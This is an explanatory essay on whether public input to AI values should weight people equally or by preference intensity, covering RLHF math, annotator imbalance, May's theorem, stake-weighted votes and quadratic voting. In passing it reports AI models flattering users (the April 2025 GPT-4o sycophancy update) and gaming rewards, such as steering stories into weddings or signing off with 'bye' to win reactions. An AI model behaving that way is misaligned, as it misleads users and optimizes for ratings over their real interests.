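# Preference intensity versus equal weighting in public input to AI values

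## How public input reaches an AI system and where people get unequal weight

Public input to AI values means letting many people, most of whom have no part in building an AI system, influence how it behaves. A chatbot such as ChatGPT serves hundreds of millions of users from a handful of models, so a decision about what it refuses to do, or how warmly it talks, affects all of them. People disagree about these decisions, and they also differ in preference intensity, which is how much a person cares about getting one outcome rather than another.

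A rule of equal weighting gives every person the same influence on each question, however strongly they feel. Ordinary majority voting works this way, so a lukewarm majority can override a minority that cares a great deal. Giving strong feelings more weight creates other problems, because people can exaggerate, vote twice or invent supporters. Political theorists have long argued over this. The argument is different for AI because many of the channels through which people influence a model already weight them unequally, often without anyone having decided that they should.

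### The routes

The most deliberate route is a vote on written principles. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) funded ten teams that tried democratic methods of choosing rules for AI systems. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes one technique for getting such rules into a model, Collective Constitutional AI. A representative body of people picks the principles, and a language model, in place of human raters, ranks possible outputs by how well they fit those principles.

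Ratings collected for training get less attention. Annotators see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that major companies employ full-time teams for this, and proposes showing ordinary users two answers side by side instead. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are even cheaper. *Constraining Participation* (2024) points out that ChatGPT's buttons collect individual reactions and discourage users from discussing what they are rating with each other.

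On a public leaderboard, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or marks both as bad. These votes rank finished models and affect models' behaviour indirectly, through developers who want a high ranking.

Petitions go directly to the company rather than through training. When OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it for paying subscribers, as National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* recounts. OpenAI withdrew it from the app again on 13 February 2026. La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) reports that a petition against that decision had passed 21,000 signatures and that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users selected the model on a given day. For a service of ChatGPT's size, that is still hundreds of thousands of people, many more than signed,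 but neither figure measures how much any of them minded losing the model.

### From a comparison to changed behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. Annotators compare pairs of answers from a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. If several people judge the same pair, the developers may combine their judgements, for instance by majority rule. They then train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, to score any answer with a single number.

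The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out as follows. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

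The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, on average over all the comparisons in the dataset.

For a single pair of answers, A and B, if a share p of the judgements favours A, the best-fitting gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41, and a 90–10 split gives 2.20. The gap grows with the size of the majority, but it would be the same if everyone in that majority were nearly indifferent.

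In the last step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by a parameter τ (tau). In Liu and colleagues' exact solution, the trained model's probability for an answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward model's score, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

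If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and raters split 60–40 for A, the trained model gives A 60% of the time with τ at 1 and about 98% of the time with τ at 0.1. Engineers choose τ largely to keep training stable, but it also determines whether the answer preferred by 40% of raters appears 40% of the time or about 2% of the time.

Heavy optimization can push a model well past anything its raters wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of an OpenAI team that over-trained a model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Weddings scored well, and the model steered every story into a wedding party. Reaction buttons can also mislead, because when people press them is a poor guide to what they want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained towards answers likely to earn a "love" reaction. The share of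 messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original model to 2.8% in the most heavily trained one, which sometimes closed conversations for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the training picked up that pattern.

### Where influence becomes unequal

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats alignment as a group decision based on a sample. Each item in the sample is the preference of one person, chosen at random from the whole population, on one issue, chosen with probability proportional to its importance. Qiu proves that on two-option questions, a majority vote over a large enough sample will very probably come close to the best available result. The paper defines the value of an outcome as the share of the population that agrees with it, so how strongly people feel does not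 count. This makes the model a useful standard of equal weighting to compare with real feedback, which departs from it in who takes part, how often each person counts, and how much each judgement counts.

No existing channel draws its participants at random from everyone the system affects. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses leaderboard votes, of which 716,620 came with English prompts, 132,682 with Chinese, 21,987 with Spanish, and fewer than 20,000 each with Hindi, Arabic and French. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) observes that annotators for RLHF have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. Some companies also screen annotators for their opinions. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers' judgements at least 75% of the time. Public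 consultations have a milder version of the problem. Some teams that OpenAI funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others.

Among the people who give input, some count many times more than others. The standard training objective averages over comparisons, so a person who supplies a thousand of them has a thousand terms in the average. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for three public datasets. The oldest, from Anthropic, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. The median person made 19 comparisons in PRISM, which had 1,500 participants, and 67 in the newer Community Alignment dataset, which had 3,603. The Anthropic data also combine ratings without recording who gave which, so nobody can even out the weights afterward. Feedback buttons produce the same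 imbalance without anyone planning it. Of 526 respondents in the survey behind *Constraining Participation*, 76% had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and just over half of those did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

If a dataset records who made each judgement, it is easy to correct for unequal weight by averaging each person's judgements first and then averaging across people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computes one of its statistics with and without this correction, and the results differ by less than a point in every category. So heavy raters don't necessarily distort the results, but they do when their preferences differ from everyone else's, as one would expect if people rate more because they care more.

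How much a single judgement counts depends on several technical choices. An ordinary comparison has no place to record strength, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain, so a deep moral commitment looks the same in the data as a passing taste. In some datasets, including the one that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, annotators do mark how strong each preference is. About 26% of the judgements in that dataset are ties, which the researchers leave out of training and evaluation, so a judgement of indifference has no weight. If developers combine several judgements by majority before training, a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split become the same label, whereas keeping the percentage preserves the difference. Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the reliable ones more influence on the scores. Reliability here means consistency with the fitted scores, and a person can be consistent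 without caring much.

Developers also combine several reward signals, and the mixture matters as much as the votes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This reward gave users' ratings more influence even if nobody rated more often. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

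Whether unequal weighting is unfair depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have some authority of their own to decide. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so an annotator on that project whose ratings counted for little lost nothing he was owed. Coyne thinks that no annotator has the authority to decide alone, but that a random or representative group could have it if the developers agreed to be bound by its decisions. The choice between equal weighting and intensity becomes a question of legitimacy when people take part on their own behalf or on behalf of a public.

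### Intensity, stakes and a running example

Intensity is easy to confuse with stakes, which are how much a person stands to gain or lose from a decision, but the two can differ. In late 2026, the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked OpenAI to reverse its plan to retire a voice feature on 11 December, partly for accessibility reasons. A user who finds typing difficult may have a great deal to lose and never hear of the petition, while another who types easily but has grown fond of one of the voices may sign at once and send it to ten friends.

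In a hypothetical case, a hundred people must decide two yes-or-no questions, X and Y, about an assistant they all share.

| Group | Wants | Cares about X | Cares about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | Yes on both | 1 unit each | 3 units each |
| 40 people | No on both | 3 units each | 1 unit each |

We assume for now that a unit of intensity means the same for everyone. By headcount, the sixty win both questions, 60 to 40. When we add up intensity instead, they still win Y, 180 to 40, but lose X, 120 to 60. Each person has four units in total, so the forty are no more passionate overall than the sixty, but they care most about a different question.

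RLHF on pooled feedback would miss this, just as the ballot does. With one comparison per person on each question, the score gap is 0.41 in favour of yes on both X and Y. A similar case has come up in practice. One of the teams that OpenAI funded found, in every session, a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

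### Four ways to gain influence

If the forty want to do better on X, they could try four different tactics. People who complain about "brigading" or "gaming the vote" tend to conflate them.

Mobilization means recruiting other real people to take part on one's side. If the forty recruit 21 outsiders who share their views, "no" wins on X by 61 to 60. If the newcomers also vote on Y, "no" wins there too, even though the forty hardly cared about Y and the sixty cared a lot.

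Repeated voting is one person submitting several votes or ratings on the same question. A careful election prevents this, but pooled feedback does not, and there a person's weight is in effect their share of the ratings. If each of the forty people who favour no rates X twice, while the sixty who favour yes rate it once, the count becomes 80 to 60 for no. The score gap moves from 0.41 in favour of yes to 0.29 in favour of no. The result for Y does not change unless the forty also repeat their ratings of Y.

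In coordinated voting, real people agree on how to cast their ballots to gain influence. Under a headcount, the forty lose to the sixty however they coordinate. They also have nothing to offer in a vote trade, because the sixty already win both questions. Coordination can start to help once a ballot lets voters move weight from one question to another.

A false identity is an account or respondent that is counted as a separate person but is not one. Twenty-one false accounts would give the forty the same 61 to 60 lead on X as twenty-one recruits, although only the recruits are people who will have to live with the assistant. Anyone who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart.

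## The case for counting each person equally

If each of the hundred gets one vote per question and nobody else can vote, the forty can do little about X except change the minds of some of the sixty. Defenders of equal weighting think that is as it should be. Their claim is about what people owe one another when they disagree about a single decision they must all live with. It doesn't depend on the sixty being right about X, or even having thought much about it.

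### What an equal vote expresses

*Democracy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Peter Singer's argument that anyone who insists on their own answer, whatever the others want, is in effect claiming to be dictator on that matter. These claims cannot all succeed, and Singer held that an equal say is a fair compromise because each person gives up as much as the others do. If the people who insisted hardest got extra votes, they would give up less than the rest, and the compromise would no longer be fair. Jeremy Waldron also defends equal votes, as a way of respecting everyone's view of a common problem.

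Christiano (1990), in *Political Equality*, treats votes as a resource. He argues that people should have equal shares of the means of deciding about the features of a society that affect nearly everyone in it. On this view, a voting procedure distributes influence rather than measuring how much good each option would do, so someone who objects that the count ignored how much she cared has misunderstood its purpose.

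His later work adds a reason for making the shares visibly equal. People have a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as equals, and they are fallible and biased judges of interests, including their own. Anyone can check that everybody had one vote, but if the forty received three votes each on X, the sixty would have to trust that the forty really do feel three times as strongly.

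Niko Kolodny is more concerned with rank. Political decisions direct the use of force, and control over force usually settles who holds other kinds of power, so people with a larger say in politics rank above everyone else. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes his conclusion: "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." This argument applies only partly to AI, because a company that makes its chatbot blunter coerces nobody. The widest gap in power over the chatbot is also between the company and its users, and it would remain however the users' votes were counted.

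Equal weighting also means that nobody has to judge who feels most strongly, and nobody gains by exaggerating on a two-option question. Influence doesn't depend on spare time, as it does with pooled feedback, where a retired enthusiast can easily submit fifty ratings for each one from a nurse who works nights.

### May's theorem

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Christiano uses the theorem to explain what is egalitarian about majority rule. Each voter votes for option A, votes for option B or abstains, and the result is a win for A, a win for B or a tie. The conditions are:

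- Decisiveness: every possible set of ballots produces exactly one of those results.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every vote for A becomes a vote for B and the reverse, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards A while nobody moves away, A wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the counts can matter. Suppose 40 people vote for A, 40 vote for B and 20 abstain. If everyone who voted changed sides, neutrality would require the result to reverse, but the counts would still be 40 and 40, so the result would also have to stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements. If one abstainer then votes for A, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for A, and A keeps winning as the other nineteen join, which brings the count to 60–40. The same steps work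 for any pair of unequal counts, and for B as well as A, so the larger count always wins.

Other familiar rules fail at least one condition. A rule that lists the forty by name and gives them three votes each violates anonymity. A two-thirds requirement violates neutrality because it needs a default for when neither side reaches two-thirds, and the default then wins with less support than its rival would need. In a vote on an AI system, the default would presumably be whatever the company's model already does.

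May's theorem covers ballots that record which option a person prefers but not how strongly, like an ordinary comparison in RLHF. If people instead marked a number from −3 to 3, adding up the numbers would pass all four tests. Swapping two people's ballots would leave the total unchanged, reversing every sign would reverse the result, and raising one person's number would break a tie. Adding up the square roots of the strengths people mark, with the signs restored, would also pass, and quadratic voting rests on a related idea. So a person who wants intensity to count can still accept anonymity. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that passes the tests when ballots leave out intensity, but he did not prove that ballots should leave it out.

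The theorem also covers only choices between two options. Suppose five users must choose whether an assistant answers a risky question, answers with a warning, or refuses. Two of them rank the options answer, warn, refuse. One ranks them warn, refuse, answer, and the other two rank them refuse, answer, warn. Majorities then prefer answering to warning by 4 to 1, warning to refusing by 3 to 2, and refusing to answering by 3 to 2. Christiano works through a case with this pattern and points out that if the group votes on two of the options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third will win. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the votes even though everybody has one vote, and an AI company that consults the public can set that order.

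### The intensity problem

Equal votes can be in everyone's interest as well as fair. Under the Rae–Taylor theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule maximizes each person's expected benefit if each is equally likely to prefer either of two options. This assumes that people do not know how often they will be in the majority. The assumption fits the forty poorly, because they lose on both X and Y and so have a fair idea of how often they will be outvoted.

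Robert Dahl made this difficulty a standard problem of political science in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He observed that a person who finds majority rule reasonable when both sides care about equally might find it intolerable when a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority passionately prefers another. He thought that probably no one would defend the rule for every situation. In *A Rejoinder* (1957), he asked whether anyone can construct rules for social decisions that take account of such differences in intensity. X involves a difference of this kind, since forty people lose three units each so that sixty can gain one each.

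Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrated the problem with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Mr. and Mrs. Jones and Mrs. Smith have mild preferences. Mr. Smith is tired after listening to chamber music all afternoon, cannot face bridge or a film, and very much wants them to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey wrote that some theorists find it easy to say Mr. Smith ought to have his way, because it is fairer and less likely to end in a quarrel.

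Most hosts would agree, and so might most egalitarians, for one evening among friends who know Mr. Smith well enough to believe him. But he will play grudgingly if the others choose bridge, and a host who gives way to avoid sulking rewards it. Mrs. Smith, who might have played anything cheerfully, then gets less of what she wants because she is easygoing. If the group met every week, she would do best to become more difficult.

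Kendall and Carey explicitly denied that intense preferences should prevail just because they are intense. They were more interested in cooperation, and argued that a system that fails to win as much of it as it could is unstable and defeats its own purposes. This gives even someone who thinks the forty have no claim in fairness a reason to take notice of them, since users who feel overridden may stop giving feedback or leave.

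Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, quotes Dahl as concluding that constitutional and procedural rules offer no solution. According to the notes, he thought American democracy lasted because most citizens agreed on basic values, which eliminated the most divisive options before anyone voted. The users of a worldwide chatbot probably agree less on basic values.

### What egalitarians can offer the forty

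The most familiar way to protect a minority is to put some matters beyond the reach of any vote. If equal votes are justified because they treat people publicly as equals, a majority may not use them to take away other people's votes or basic civil liberties. Whether this helps the forty depends on what X is about. If X is whether the assistant's developer may publish users' private conversations, the forty can reply that the majority has no right to give away their privacy. But suppose the forty are devout, and X is whether the assistant should write jokes about religion for users who request them. The forty have no obvious right to stop other people from getting these jokes, and if anyone has a right here, it is the people who request them. Rights therefore don't protect the forty in this case, even though they feel as strongly as they do about their privacy.

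Discussion might get them further. Each of the sixty would lose only one unit by giving way on X, and eleven changes of mind would turn 60–40 into 49–51. Joshua Cohen's account of democracy asks citizens to justify laws to one another with reasons that all of them can accept, and the forty may have such a reason. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the problem of what to do when disagreement remains. Someone then has to count votes, and the majority wins as before. This happened to the strongly opposed participants in the OpenAI-funded sessions. Deliberation also gives more influence to people who argue well and are willing to take part, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once saw as a reason to doubt that political power could ever be equal.

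Of the egalitarian replies, bargaining comes closest to accounting for intensity. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Structure of the Models*, a chapter republished by Econlib, argue that a voting rule should be judged by its results over a series of issues, where people who care about different things can trade votes. If X and Y are the only issues, the forty have nothing to trade. Bundling the two questions would not help them either, because each of the sixty gets four units from "yes" on both and only three from the forty's preferred package, "no" on X and "yes" on Y.

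A third question, Z, could change this. Suppose Z splits the sixty into two camps of thirty, whose members each care three units about the result, while the forty are indifferent. Either camp would benefit from voting "no" on X in return for the forty's votes on Z, since each member would give up one unit on X to gain three on Z. "No" would then win X by 70 to 30.

These trades require people to know each other's preferences and hold each other to promises. Strangers who press feedback buttons or vote on a leaderboard can do neither. Christiano accepts that majority rule reflects intensity only when people trade or vote strategically, but he stresses that success depends on information and coalition-building skill, which people have in unequal amounts. The deals are also unstable. In his five-voter example, two voters make a trade that benefits both, which gives another two a reason to make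 a rival deal that undoes the first.

If no such third question ever comes up, the forty are what political theorists call a persistent minority, a group that keeps losing because the same people keep outnumbering it. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that strict majority rule then conflicts with political equality itself, because it ignores the power people have through being numerous. One remedy that still counts each person equally is to let a group with 40% of the people settle roughly 40% of the questions. If X and Y are the only questions and the sixty choose first, they would take Y and leave X to the forty. Adding up everyone's intensities gives the same two results, but this method only requires people to report which question matters more to them, not how strongly they feel. It also requires stable, identifiable groups, and opinions about a chatbot rarely divide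 people so neatly.

### Drawing a panel by lot

Random selection weights people equally by giving everyone affected the same chance of a seat and each person seated one vote. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviews Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about using this approach in AI policy, and remarks that polling gives only broad indications of how the public may judge different regulatory proposals. A standing council that revised a model's written constitution could also fill its seats by lot.

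When a panel is chosen by lot, volunteering does not improve anyone's odds of selection, so the panel should not fill up with enthusiasts the way a comment page does. This has a drawback for the forty, since their only advantage on X is that they care more about it. A panel of fifteen drawn from the hundred would contain six of them on average, and they would hold a majority of its seats in about 19% of draws. If millions of users divided in the same proportions, a panel of 101 would give their side a majority only about 2% of the time. A larger and more representative panel reproduces their defeat more reliably. A panel can still give the forty a hearing, because fifteen people with a few days to spend on X might find out how much it matters to some of them.

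A more radical lottery would decide each question by drawing a separate ballot at random. Everyone would have the same chance of settling X, and the forty's side would win 40% of the time. But the lottery takes no account of how strongly people feel, so the forty would have the same chance of winning Y, which they hardly care about and the sixty care about a great deal. Over both questions, majority rule satisfies preferences that add up to 240 units. The lottery would satisfy 208 on average, while "no" on X with "yes" on Y would satisfy 300.

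### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue against equality as the ideal. They propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how differently the options would affect their interests, understood broadly as human flourishing. Strong feelings alone do not entitle someone to more power. They support equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, which they believe is the case in a general election.

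Existing practice supports weighting votes by stakes more than egalitarians tend to notice. Towns give people elsewhere no vote on town matters. Individual rights fit the same pattern, since nobody else has a comparable stake in what a person thinks or where she lives. The argument from respect can also be used against equal votes. If people have very different amounts to lose, a rule that lets the barely affected outvote the gravely affected does not obviously show equal respect for both. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make this objection to Christiano, whose case for equal votes rests on giving people's interests equal consideration.

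They back the principle with a theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that adjusts this number, if desired, to give priority to those who are worse off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes according to their interests, the option with more weight behind it also has the higher total of f(I) over the whole group, because each person's weight equals what she stands to gain or lose on that scale. If the units in the running example measured stakes, each of the forty would have three votes on X and one on Y, and the results would be "no" on X and "yes" on Y, as when intensities were added up. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is still needed when the stakes are known, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option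 they favor.

Computer scientists study this idea as the distortion of a voting rule, which measures how much worse its winner can be for people's total welfare because the rule lacks information about how much they gain or lose. On X, if welfare is the total of the units satisfied, majority rule picks an option worth 60 when one worth 120 was available, a ratio of 2. If each of the forty had cared 300 units, the ratio would have been 200. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, note that distortion has no upper limit without further assumptions. They argue that some information about stakes is often available, and they work out how far reweighting voters by it can limit distortion.

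*Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that unequal weights need not bring back the differences of rank that worry Kolodny, provided the weights track unequal stakes. The critics of equal votes seem right on this point. If people who cannot type had more say than others over whether a voice feature is kept, but no more say over anything else, nobody would think they held a higher rank.

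The harder question is who sets the weights. Egalitarians can find a good reply in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's discussion of moral competence. People differ in how well they recognize and promote interests, but above a minimum threshold Brighouse and Fleurbaey would treat everyone alike, because there is no publicly acceptable way to grade people and a low grade would hurt. Being told that one has little to lose is less insulting than being told that one is a poor judge of right and wrong, but someone still has to say it, and for a chatbot that would probably be the company. Proponents of weighting also disagree about how to measure stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would derive them from a theory of justice, whereas Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy and think the other view is open to serious objections.

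The case for weighting votes by stakes is strong where the differences are large and obvious, as with accessibility, and weak where the parties dispute what counts as a loss. Even when votes count equally, voluntary voting sometimes roughly adjusts for how much people care. If 21 of the sixty don't care enough to vote on X, the forty win 40 to 39.

### Strong feelings about other people's lives

Stakes are hard to assess from outside, and strength of feeling is an unreliable guide to them, partly because people have strong feelings about lives other than their own. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, Dworkin distinguished in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He argued that treating people with equal concern means respecting their personal preferences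 and ignoring their external ones, because counting both amounts to double counting. If I want a benefit and ten friends also want me to have it, a tally that includes their wishes counts my benefit eleven times. A person whom nobody likes gets his counted once, or less than once if others want him to go without.

The jokes about religion show how this affects X. Suppose that one of the three units each of the forty feels is about what the assistant writes in that person's own conversations, and the other two are about what it writes for strangers. Suppose the sixty are thinking only of their own use. If all the intensity counts, "no" wins by 120 to 60. With the external part removed, "yes" wins by 60 to 40. If only personal preferences count, intensity overturns the majority on X exactly when more than half of what the forty feel is about their own use of the assistant.

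Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering welfare. Satisfying a person's desire that someone else be treated fairly does not benefit that person in the way that satisfying their desire for ice cream does. Adding up the intensities of both kinds of desire therefore does not measure how well people's lives go, and a utilitarian who wanted to maximize welfare would have no use for the total.

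Dworkin's remedy, however, would exclude some preferences that should count. Consider a user who wants the assistant to refuse when teenagers ask for help with starving themselves. Her preference is entirely external, but it would be perverse to exclude it for that reason. Personal and external preferences are also hard to separate in practice. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) discusses altruistic and antisocial preferences, external preferences, and personal preferences that are based on external ones. A believer who no longer enjoys using an assistant because of what it writes for other people has a preference of this last kind. Her loss of enjoyment is real and personal, but it would not exist without her views about strangers.

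Equal weighting doesn't filter out external preferences either. All sixty could have voted to annoy the devout, and the ballots wouldn't show it. But equal weighting limits the influence of such a preference, because a person who feels passionately about other people's conversations gets one vote, the same as someone who merely wants a joke. A setting that kept the jokes out of the forty's own conversations would address their personal stake in X without a vote.

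## The case for quadratic voting and other limited budgets of votes

Christiano argued for equal votes on the grounds that people should have equal shares of the means of deciding. One vote per question is the usual way to divide those means equally. Another is to give each person the same budget of votes and let them choose how to divide it among the questions. A woman who put many of her votes on X would have more votes there than her neighbours and fewer on everything else, but any of them could have divided their votes the same way.

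This change preserves much of what egalitarians want. Such a ballot still meets May's condition of anonymity. It also preserves Singer's compromise, because people who insist on X have to give way elsewhere. A company doesn't have to judge what the forty stand to lose, since they reveal how much X matters to them by how much influence over Y they give up for it. But all this requires people to have a reason to spend their budgets in proportion to how much they care, and that depends on how much of the budget each vote uses.

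### From public goods to ballots

Economists came to the problem through public goods, such as a park shared by a whole town. If a council asks people how much a park is worth to them, those who won't have to pay for it are likely to exaggerate. In the 1960s and 1970s, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out a scheme in which nobody can gain by lying alone. A person pays only if her answer changes the decision, and she pays what the change costs everyone else. But two people can gain by lying together. If each claims that the park is worth a billion dollars to them, they get the park and neither pays, because either claim would have been enough without the other.

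Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace quadratic voting back to Vickrey through a line of schemes based on the principle that a process is efficient only if people bear the marginal costs of their actions. In *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, Ledyard and Groves (1977) designed a tax that leads self-interested people to an amount of the public good that can't be changed to benefit anyone without making someone else worse off. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, describe this tax as the first use of a quadratic price for group decisions. In a simplified form of the scheme, each person asks for a little more or less of the good and pays the square of the change they request.

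Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980), in *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited*, replaced money with a stock of "influence points" that each person could spread over several public goods. An official announces a tentative plan, and people spend points to push each item up or down. Each push equals the square root of the points spent on it, so someone who puts 25 points on the library and 9 on the parks moves the library by 5 and the parks by 3. The plan is final when all the pushes cancel out, and Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that it is then efficient, given the existing taxes. They treated equal stocks as a special case, since an authority could give some people more points.

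Their method suits settings that vary by degree, such as how blunt an assistant is by default. For yes-or-no questions, the economist Glen Weyl proposed that people buy votes at a quadratic price. He developed the theory with the statistician Steven Lalley and the political case with the law professor Eric Posner. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) proposes that voters pay in dollars and the government divides the money equally among everyone. Later versions replace dollars with voice credits.

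### Why the price is a square

On a quadratic ballot, one vote on a question costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The nth vote alone costs n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 credits, or about 2n. If people can buy fractions of a vote, the marginal price at n votes is exactly 2n credits per vote.

Consider a voter who would gain u from winning, measured in credits, and who thinks that each extra vote raises her chance of winning by p. An extra vote is worth pu to her. She buys until the next one costs more than that, which happens when 2n = pu, or

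n = pu/2

A person who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. If p is the same for everyone, each side's votes total p/2 times the sum of its members' intensities, so the side with the larger sum wins without anyone having to find out each person's u.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) proved in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price gives this result for every p and every set of intensities. If n votes cost n to the power a, then by the same reasoning a person's votes are proportional to u^(1/(a − 1)). If a is 1.1, somebody who cares twice as much buys 1,024 times as many votes. If a is 4, somebody who cares three times as much buys only 1.44 times as many. The forty would then lose X by about 58 to 60, counting each of the sixty as one vote, even though their total intensity is twice that of the sixty. As a rises further, everyone ends up buying one vote, and the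 ballot becomes majority rule.

Posner and Weyl illustrate the opposite extreme with a flat price of $1 a vote. Pro would gain $1,000 from a project, Con would lose $50, and each vote shifts the chances by one percentage point. A vote is therefore worth $10 to Pro, who buys many, and 50 cents to Con, who buys none. With 21 Cons, the project would do more harm than good, but it goes ahead because none of them buys a vote. At a quadratic price, Pro would buy 5 votes and each Con a quarter of a vote, so the Cons would win 5.25 to 5.

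### The hundred people with voice credits

Suppose each of the hundred people in the running example gets 100 voice credits to divide between X and Y, and thinks an extra vote is equally likely to matter on either. The sixty care three times as much about Y as about X, so each does best by casting three times as many votes on Y. If she casts n votes on X, then n² + (3n)² = 100, and n is about 3.2. She puts 10 credits on X and 90 on Y, while each of the forty does the reverse.

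| Group | Votes on X | Votes on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who want yes | 3.2 each, 190 in all | 9.5 each, 569 in all |
| 40 people who want no | 9.5 each, 380 in all | 3.2 each, 126 in all |

"No" wins on X and "yes" wins on Y, the same results we got by adding up the intensities. The forty had nothing to bargain with, but with voice credits they don't need anyone's consent.

For the same reason, the sixty have cause to complain. Lalley and Weyl describe one vote per person as a form of rationing that blocks trades that could benefit everyone. That may be true over a long run of questions, but here each of the sixty gets three units instead of the four she got under majority rule. If the hundred voted on whether to adopt the new ballot, the sixty would be better off rejecting it. The argument for it has to be either that the forty gain 120 units while the sixty lose 60, or that losing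 every question is unfair to the forty.

### Cumulative and storable votes

Simpler vote budgets predate quadratic voting. Under cumulative voting, a person voting to fill five seats has five votes and may give them all to one candidate, which helps a minority win at least one seat. Posner and Weyl list it among the remedies for majority tyranny that "badly misfire". The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005 for groups that make a series of decisions. A committee member who abstains one month can cast two votes the next. In a common variant, everyone has one ordinary vote on each question and a bonus vote to add to whichever question they choose.

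On all these ballots, every vote takes the same number of credits. If the hundred could divide 100 votes freely between X and Y at one credit each, each of the sixty would get three times as much from a vote on Y as from a vote on X, so they would put all their votes on Y. The forty would put all theirs on X. The winners are the same as under quadratic voting, so this example doesn't show the fault. Now suppose the sixty care 1.9 units about X and 2.1 about Y, and the forty care 2.1 about X and 1.9 about Y. Hardly anyone has a strong priority, and "yes" ought to win both questions. At one credit per vote, people would still put all their votes on the question they care slightly more about.

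| Ballot | X in the running example | X when priorities are nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per question | Yes, 60–40 | Yes, 60–40 |
| 100 votes to divide freely | No, 4,000–0 | No, 4,000–0 |
| One vote per question and one bonus vote | No, 80–60 | No, 80–60 |
| 100 voice credits, quadratic price | No, 380–190 | Yes, 403–297 |
| Sum of intensities | No, 120–60 | Yes, 114–84 |

The sixty might anticipate this and move some votes to X. The result would then depend on how well each side guessed what the other would do, which doesn't measure how much anyone cares.

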